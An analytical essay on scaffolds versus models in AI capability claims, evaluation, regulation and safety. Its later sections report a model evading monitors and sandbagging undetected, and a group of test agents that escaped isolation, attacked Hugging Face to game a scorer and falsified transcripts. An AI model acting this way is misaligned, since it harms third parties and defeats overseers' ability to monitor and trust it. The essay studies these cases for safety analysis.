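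## What follows for claims about capability

Companies usually announce a new ability under the name of a model, whatever scaffold they tested it in. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI had arrived.

### What OpenAI and ARC Prize said

Brockman's claim that AGI has arrived is hard to test because he did not commit to which model it describes. He told reporters "I think it might be about this model," referring to GPT-6 Astra, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as leaving the verdict to the reader and then adding "I think we're there." Days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived,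 and Brockman replied that the AGI era is beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

In its launch post, OpenAI calls Astra the world's most intelligent model but doesn't call it AGI. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described AGI as "a very poorly defined term", according to the Hindustan Times.

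Brockman's main example was computer use, Astra's ability to operate ordinary software. In Forlini (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, he treats this as a possible start of the AGI era. But only a scaffolded system can use a computer, because something has to show the model the screen and carry out its clicks. OpenAI improved the Codex harness at the same time, so the speedup it claims, with web tasks taking about half as long as with GPT-5.6 Sol, combines the effects of a new model and a new scaffold.

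ARC Prize, whose games produced the most quoted score, called Astra a "step-function change" but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, one of ARC Prize's founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

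### 99.9% beside 7.8%

Many reports repeated OpenAI's comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW later admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison too, and that its follow-up article about AGI had described Astra as reaching human parity on the same basis.

Fortune updated its launch report the next day to explain that Astra's 99.9% score came from a more powerful harness. The corrected version also gives a standard-harness score of 66%, while ARC Prize's table lists 62.7%. TNW found the 66% figure in a post by François Chollet. Fortune still compares both of Astra's scores with Sol's 7.8% without specifying which harness Sol used.

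The programmer Simon Willison published the necessary facts on launch day: both scores, the cost of each, and the name of the harness used for the higher one.

### Figures that changed after publication

In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that several scores had changed within hours. Some had changed back by the next day.

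| Score | First version | Late that afternoon | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, exploits for recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run. It said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the performance available to users. Variation of a few points could account for the smaller changes, but Fable 5.1's mathematics score fell by almost ten. OpenAI gave a more specific explanation for the last row, saying that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy for Sol.

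Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also rose, from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists to 99.9% in the published post. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for Astra at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI probably just switched to the higher-scoring row. This fits its stated practice of reporting the maximum score at any effort. Both scores are real, but a reader who saw only the percentages couldn't have known why they differed.

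Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the late changes, because the model and the test conditions often change in the last days before a launch. The archived copies don't show why OpenAI made the edits. Some of them helped its rivals. One raised Fable 5.1's score on a medical test from 56.6% to 58.1%.

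### Model or system in definitions of AGI

Most definitions of AGI refer to "systems". OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The OpenAI Mission*, by Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated systems", and OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A 1997 definition quoted by METR also refers to AI systems that are usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

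The word "system" doesn't settle much, because people also call a model an AI system. But most economically valuable work requires tools and records, so the definition in OpenAI's charter most naturally applies to a finished product. If Astra outperformed people at most such work when it ran in Codex, it would meet the definition even if it could do little without Codex. Objecting that a score came from a harness therefore doesn't rebut a claim based on the charter. A better objection is that solving puzzle games isn't economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* cites more relevant evidence, including a score of 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. But without human scores for comparison, that doesn't show that Astra outperforms people.

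ARC Prize counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can learn, and is no less efficient than they are at learning them. But ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve its games in the Standard harness, which comes close to treating AGI as a property of the model. Hendrycks and colleagues go further by switching off external tools when they test long-term memory.

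In 2023, Google DeepMind published its levels of AGI, a scale of performance. METR's summary lists five levels, beginning with "Emerging", which means matching unskilled people at non-physical tasks. The same model might reach one level alone and a higher one in a good scaffold, so anyone who places Astra on this scale has to specify whether they are rating the model or the scaffolded system.

The ARC-AGI-3 result meets one definition of AGI but not another. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research firm Forrester, defines AGI as software that can pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It concludes that Astra has reached the first of its four stages, partly because Astra wrote its own program libraries during the games and learned within a single session. Forrester says, though, that this learning needed OpenAI's memory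 features and "dies with the run". ARC Prize ran the same tests and doesn't call the result AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues would count losing everything at the end of a session as a serious failure of memory. Forrester's first stage also requires only effective work within one domain under close supervision, which many people would not call general.

Gary Marcus criticized Huang for offering "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but he judged Astra by a separate list of ten requirements and said it met one or two of them. Forrester thinks several of the ten describe superintelligence. A verdict on Astra therefore depends on the definition used as well as the scaffold.

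### What success and failure show

Suppose there is an even chance that a model has some general ability, such as working out the rules of unfamiliar games. The percentages in this table are invented to illustrate why the same score can be strong evidence of that ability in one scaffold and weak evidence in another.

| Result | Chance of this result if the model has the ability | Chance if it doesn't | Chance that it has the ability, given the result |
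|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in a scaffold that deletes its reasoning | 80% | 99% | 45% |
| Fails in a general scaffold with memory and tools | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| Succeeds in that general scaffold | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| Succeeds in a scaffold written for these games | 95% | 90% | 51% |

A model's first failure at a task hardly changes the estimate of its ability, because most models capable of the task would fail too. In one real case, OpenAI found a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, and Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning and compact its history. OpenAI had suspected the test conditions because Sol had done well at other games. For example, it had won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after Sol's training data ended. Failure becomes better evidence of inability as testers try more scaffolds that suit the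 model.

Success in a general scaffold proves only that the model and scaffold together can do the task. Crediting the model depends on the 5% in the third row, which assumes that the scaffold supplies memory and tools but no important part of the solution. AlphaGeometry's deduction engine supplies a large part, so the figure for a scaffold like that would have to be much higher.

Success in the last row is almost no evidence of general ability, because the scaffold's author may have solved the games already. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet draws the line between the last two rows by ruling out harnesses made to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that the provider didn't develop for the benchmark and offers to all its customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.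 Some scaffolds fall in between. For example, PRO-LONG's log contains no solutions, but its designers developed PRO-LONG partly on these games.

Enthusiasts go wrong when they treat 99.9% as the score of Astra alone, and go further wrong when they attribute the whole improvement over Sol's 7.8% to a better model. Nor does a leap on one benchmark show an equally large leap in general ability. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, gave Astra 61 at launch, the same as Sol. (It released a harder version of the index the next day.)

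Some sceptics make the opposite mistake. TNW's headline attributes the 99.9% score to "a harness, not the model", but the harness can't explain that score by itself, because Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with the same two features. TNW also contrasts the system that got the score with the model OpenAI sells. This is partly unfair, because OpenAI sells the memory features too, and TNW notes that any developer can use them.

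Anyone who discounts Astra's 99.9% because it could keep its reasoning should be equally wary of Sol's 7.8%, because the harness deleted Sol's reasoning. Astra's 62.7% was also obtained with a scaffold, the Standard harness, so it is not the score of the model alone.

### What a complete claim states

Proposals for better reporting cover much the same information. Chen wants scores reported with the model version, time and computing budget, harness and grading method, and he wants companies that revise a score to say what changed. ARC Prize's testing policy requires it to label the harness, declare any tools and report costs at retail prices. If it leaves out a reasoning level, it has to explain why. ARC Prize also publishes replays of ARC-AGI-3 runs, so anyone can check what the model did. The policy caps each run at $10,000, though every score in ARC Prize's table for Astra cost more than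 $17,000.

METR (2026) gave a fuller account than most in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It listed the model versions it received and its access to the model's reasoning, and disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post. It also warned that Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Readers would need to know how METR did this even if they had a full description of the model and scaffold.

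OpenAI's launch post has one good example of reporting a scaffold's effect. It gives the rate of unsafe behaviour in a computer-use test with and without Auto-review, a feature that checks the agent's actions. Auto-review lowered Sol's rate from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%.

A complete version of the 99.9% claim would contain at least this information:

| What to state | Astra's highest ARC-AGI-3 score |
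|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort |
| Scaffold | Provider Adapter, which keeps hidden reasoning and compacts long histories |
| Tools | The actions in each game, with no code interpreter or web search |
| Budget | $18,817 for one run, the best of six at different effort levels |
| Who built the scaffold | ARC Prize, using features that OpenAI designed for its API |
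| Data used in building it | OpenAI had tried both features on the 25 public games |
| Data used in the test | The 55 semi-private games |

The scaffold's version matters as well as its name. At launch OpenAI was testing a way for Astra to keep notes in Codex and search its earlier context windows, and planned to make this the default within weeks. Scores for "Astra in Codex" from before and after that change describe different systems, even if the weights are the same.

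## What follows for evaluation, regulation and monitoring

A pre-release safety test has the same weakness as a launch-day score, because it describes the model only in the scaffolds that the testers tried. Suppose a company decides to add protections to any model that completes at least half of a set of dangerous tasks. Its new model completes 35% in the best scaffold available, so the company releases it without the protections. Six months later, someone with an ordinary account builds a scaffold in which the model completes 55%. The weights haven't changed, and the test was accurate when the company ran it, but it no longer describes what users can do with the model. A jump of this size is realistic, given that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games ranged from 13.3% to 98.8% depending on the scaffold.

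### Measuring a scaffold in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare such gains across different tests, so they converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If C is the amount of computation that trained a model, and C′ is the amount it would take to train a model that does equally well without the improvement, then

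compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

They applied this to scaffolds and to other improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as prompts, tools and further training on selected data. One of their examples is LATS, a scaffold in which a model generates several possible next steps, reflects on them and searches for the best path. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much computation to train, so LATS improved GPT-3.5 more than a tenfold increase in training computation would have.

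| Improvement | What it adds | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Further training to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates | 1 |
| Chain of thought | A prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
| LATS | A search over possible steps | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 |
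| Verification | A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and some of their figures rest on very little data. They estimated a gain of about 400 for LATS on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, by assuming that every tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. LATS added 39 points to the score of a plain ReAct loop, and 10^(39/15) is about 400. The same kind of extrapolation gave a gain of 1,200,000 on competition mathematics for a model trained on cleaned-up scientific papers, with voting used to choose its answers. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high.

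Expressing a gain as training compute can also mislead even when the arithmetic is right. More training compute usually improves a model at nearly everything, while LATS helps with problems that suit a search. If LATS raises GPT-3.5's HumanEval score as much as ten times the training compute would, that doesn't make GPT-3.5 equal to a model trained with ten times the compute.

Later estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* put the gain from training models such as o1 to reason at around 10, with a range of 1 to 100. For the Claude models it examined, about half the gain seemed to come from the training and half from letting the model reason for longer. About a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement.

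Gundlach and colleagues measured scaffolds by running cost instead. In the best cases, switching from a general scaffold to a specialized one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. The price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so they equate the saving with roughly two years of progress. Their baseline was a single general scaffold, which may have been weak, and they call the work a first pass.

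They also point out that people discuss the security of scaffolds much less than that of model weights, although a stolen scaffold could improve many models at once. How much a thief would gain depends on how closely the developer has fitted the scaffold to one model.

For safety testing, the resources these improvements require matter as much as their size. Davidson and colleagues found that the extra training typically took less than 1% of the original compute, and LATS needed no extra training. A great many people can build a scaffold for a leading model, although only a few companies can train one. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protections start below the level of ability considered dangerous. In the example above, a company that set its trigger at 30% instead of 50% would have protected the model before anyone built the better scaffold. A wide buffer also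 restricts models that never become dangerous, and nobody knows how wide it should be, because that depends on scaffolds that don't exist yet.

### What testers have to try

Developers' own safety policies recognize the problem. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, calls for testing with the best scaffolds available at the time and treats any one-off result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says that testers should add scaffolding, so that they also assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the model was the same. (Anthropic has since rewritten that policy.)

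The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to elicit a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods, including scaffolding, tools and more computing time. They must match the effort a realistic wrongdoer could make, as well as the scaffolds and tools the model will have in ordinary use. They must also set safety margins that allow for later improvements, and update their safety report if new tools or integrations materially undermine the reasons they gave for releasing the model.

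That last duty may matter most, since no one can test a model in a scaffold that doesn't exist yet. It is also the hardest to carry out. OpenAI knows when it changes Codex, but it may not know what a customer has built on its API, and the developer of a model with downloadable weights may never find out what others have built with it.

A tester who uses an excellent scaffold can still underestimate a model by stopping the agent early. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on the computation an agent may use changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the field appears to be advancing.

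### What the law attaches duties to

The EU's AI Act defines models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. An AI system is one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. According to the Act's preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

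Suppose a firm builds an agent on GPT-6 Astra to screen job applications. As the model's provider, OpenAI must document the model and tell firms that build on it what it can and can't do. Because the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", OpenAI must also test it and reduce that risk. The firm is the provider of the system, and because hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, it needs risk management, automatic record-keeping and human oversight.

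If the same firm builds a coding agent instead, the high-risk rules mostly don't apply, even if its scaffold makes Astra much better at something dangerous. The firm doesn't become responsible for the model either, because writing a scaffold uses no training compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

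California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concentrate on the developers of the largest models. SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, is similar, but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

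| Law | Main unit | How it decides what to cover | A firm that only builds a scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | General-purpose AI model | Generality, with the strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, rules for systems | AI system | Mainly what the system is for | Covered, with heavy duties if the use is high-risk |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Frontier model and its developer | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Not covered |

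The American laws partly cover scaffolds. SB 53 requires large developers to consider risks from using their models internally, and companies usually run their models in scaffolds. But developers have to publish a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, so a new scaffold, which doesn't change the model's weights, may not require one.

Training-compute thresholds can also understate the effect of reasoning training. According to Epoch AI, this training probably added less than 20% to the compute used for the original models, but it improved performance on three benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* cites the tenfold gain in its analysis of laws that use such thresholds. By that estimate, a model trained with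 2 × 10²⁵ operations could, after reasoning training, perform on those benchmarks like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, yet California's law would count only the small increase in compute.

Legislators still have a practical reason to base thresholds on training compute. A company can estimate it before training begins, and only a few companies come near the threshold. A law that covered every capable scaffold might apply to anyone who writes a loop of a few dozen lines of code.

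### Whether safety belongs to the model

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on the model itself "upstream" safety and work on a system in the setting where it is used "downstream" safety. Traditional safety engineering is downstream. For example, it assesses a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather. The American laws are mostly upstream, while the EU's law has rules of both kinds.

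The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in March 2024, that work on the model can't do much to prevent misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only say that a deadline is near and ask the reader to click. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model never receives. To refuse every such email, a model would have to refuse ordinary office emails too.

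The same is true of other misuse. A model can summarize a news story accurately, and a propagandist can then add the misleading context. A model helping with an essay has no information about whether the essay is homework. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be placed outside the model, where the harm happens. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also want testers who are independent of the developer to estimate how much risk a model adds beyond what people can already do, and to look for early signs of what attackers will soon be able to do.

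They allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. They also say their argument applies less strongly to failures other than misuse, such as accidents.

The argument shows that safety depends on context, but not that protections belong in the scaffold. A scaffold can have access to more information than the model does, and one that opened the link could warn about the page. But someone who wants to send phishing emails will write a scaffold without that check. The model is the one part that all its uses share, and an attacker can't change it if the company keeps the weights on its own servers. A refusal trained into the model then applies in every scaffold, at least until someone finds a way round it. The company can also monitor queries to the model for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor count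 this as an advantage of closed models, since misuse is easier to recognize from hundreds of queries than from one.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their post, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This seems right, and OpenAI used both kinds of protection when it released Astra. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to get round its refusals, and to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as high risk. It also runs a separate monitor whenever a customer uses Astra with tools.

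OpenAI's classification of the model also depends on a scaffold. The company rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The rating applies to the model, but it describes what the model can do under favourable conditions, much as Harding and Sharadin recommend.

### Plans in plain language

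A scaffold may also make a system easier to understand. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built around language models are safer than earlier kinds of AI because their goals, beliefs and plans are stored as sentences in a file.

They contrast this with systems that learn a goal from rewards. In one well-known case, researchers wanted a program to win a boat race and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets repeatedly. The goal it had acquired was somewhere in its weights, where nobody could read it. With a language agent, the designer can write "finish the race" in the file that holds its goals. The scaffold gives the model that sentence along with a summary of what the agent has observed, and the model writes a plan that guides what the agent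 does next. A person can read the plan to find out why the boat turned left.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an earlier estimate of about a 10% chance that, if AGI arrives, people will lose control of it with catastrophic results. They think language agents should lower this chance roughly tenfold.

The files are useful to an inspector only if they determine what the agent does. The database note in the coding agent's memory file did, since changing it would change which database the agent started. But a plan records what the model decided and may leave out why. If a model wrote "turn left to avoid the rocks" because turning left also led to more targets, the plan would be readable but misleading. The model that interprets the goal has usually been trained with rewards of its own, so the boat race problem may now occur in the model.

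Since Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote, much of the planning has moved from the scaffold's files into the reasoning that a model generates before it acts. This reasoning is still text, but few people can read it. In the Provider Adapter tests, even ARC Prize, which ran the tests, could not read the reasoning that Astra carried from one move to the next. OpenAI can read it and uses it for monitoring. Customers, regulators and independent testers can follow much less of what the system is doing, because they have to rely on the visible notes and the log of actions.

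Even the provider may learn less from the reasoning than it used to. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

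These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide what it was doing, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. It also says that Astra behaves better than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitor relied partly on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

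OpenAI had some warning, since several of its researchers co-signed a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

The case for legible scaffolds is therefore weaker than when Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made it, but part of it still holds. An agent has to act through its scaffold, so a log of its commands can show what it did even when its reasoning is hidden or unhelpful, provided the agent cannot alter the log.

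### General ability spread over a network

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents rather than in a single model or scaffolded system. They call this a patchwork AGI, meaning that the network has general intelligence but no agent in it does alone.

Their example is a financial report. Agent A takes the request and asks agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures from the filings, agent D writes code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines the results. None of the four can produce the report alone. Scaffolds help create this division of labour, because designing one for a particular field often makes the agent worse at other work. Cost also favours specialists, since a cheap one is often good enough. The network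 might improve gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better coordinator.

The example is now less persuasive than the general idea. One coding agent with web search and a Python interpreter could probably write the whole report, so using four agents is more a design choice than a response to the limits of any single agent. The same objection applies to Drexler's bounded services.

Tomašev and colleagues would recognize a patchwork AGI if a network of agents could routinely do things in a wide range of fields that no member can do alone. Testing this requires giving a single agent the same tools and budget as the network, a step that the studies of debate among models show is easy to overlook. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest watching for stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information. They propose protections including markets with built-in limits on what agents can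 do, separation from the open internet, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the network, and regulation.

### Twelve hundred agents

In July 2026 a large group of agents acted together, although OpenAI had meant to keep each one isolated. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with tens of thousands of agents that used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistakes in the test made some of the agents' tasks impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get passing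 scores on tasks they couldn't do.

METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Other agents passed on the work it assigned. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received a task that could be traced back to the coordinator. Agents also developed rules for putting work on hold or vetoing it. Some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

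The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had got their answers, as well as the answers themselves. METR understands that OpenAI had never added such a check. The agents had a way to produce the answers within hours (four, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*), but much of what the group did over the following days makes sense only in light of this belief, which new agents picked up from the message board.

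The group was therefore a better unit of analysis than the single agent for predicting and preventing the attack. A tester who ran one agent alone would have seen neither the coordination nor its results. A list of the scaffold's tools would not have helped much either, because the agents communicated through shared software that OpenAI had provided for another purpose.

The incident is weaker evidence for a patchwork AGI. The agents worked on one narrow problem, and many were copies of the same few models, so they differed more in their information and assignments than in their skills. The models also mattered. Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. Better isolation would have kept the agents apart, but a model more inclined to stay within its task might not have joined the attack even with the message board available.

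These agents are also a hard case for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, because they understood their plain-language assignments and did something else. But METR could work out why only by reading their reasoning, in about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The transcripts were not wholly reliable, since agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those METR evaluated. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

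Under the laws described above, it would be easy to identify who is responsible in a case like this, because one company ran all the agents and held nearly all the records. But in the network that Tomašev and colleagues imagine, the agents could belong to hundreds of companies, each with a log of only its own part.
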